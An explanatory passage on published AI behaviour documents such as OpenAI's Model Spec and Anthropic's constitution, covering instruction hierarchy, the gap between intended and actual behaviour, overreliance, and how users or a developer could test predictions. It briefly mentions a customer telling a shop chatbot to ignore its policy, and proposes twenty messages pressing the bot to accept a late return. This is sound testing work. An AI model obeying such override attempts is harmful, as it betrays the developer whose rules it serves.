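AI companies also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a developer's instructions above a user's when they conflict, so the developer with the online shop can expect the chatbot to keep to fourteen days even if a customer tells it to ignore the shop's policy. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants, with firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Rules are easier to apply, but someone who knows the reasons may be able to predict what a model will do when no rule applies.

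Both documents describe intended behaviour, which training may not fully produce. A developer's prompt can also change how a model behaves in a particular product. Readers who take the documents as descriptions of actual behaviour could therefore fall into overreliance. If a company says its model should admit uncertainty, for example, a reader might assume that a confident answer is well grounded. The documents also cover what a model should do in much more detail than which questions it gets wrong, so they are a poor guide to the error boundary.

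It is hard to find evidence that ordinary users read these documents, or that they predict a model's behaviour better after reading them. The onboarding experiments suggest that publishing the documents won't help much on its own, since half of the people who studied nine examples with feedback still failed to write an accurate rule. Researchers could test the documents by giving some users a one-page summary and asking all users to predict how a model will respond to new requests. They would have to score the predictions against the model's actual responses rather than the behaviour the document prescribes.

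The developer can run a similar check on her own chatbot. She could write twenty messages in which customers try to talk it into accepting a late return, use the published document to predict the replies, and send the messages. Any reply that differs from her prediction shows where she can't rely on the document.
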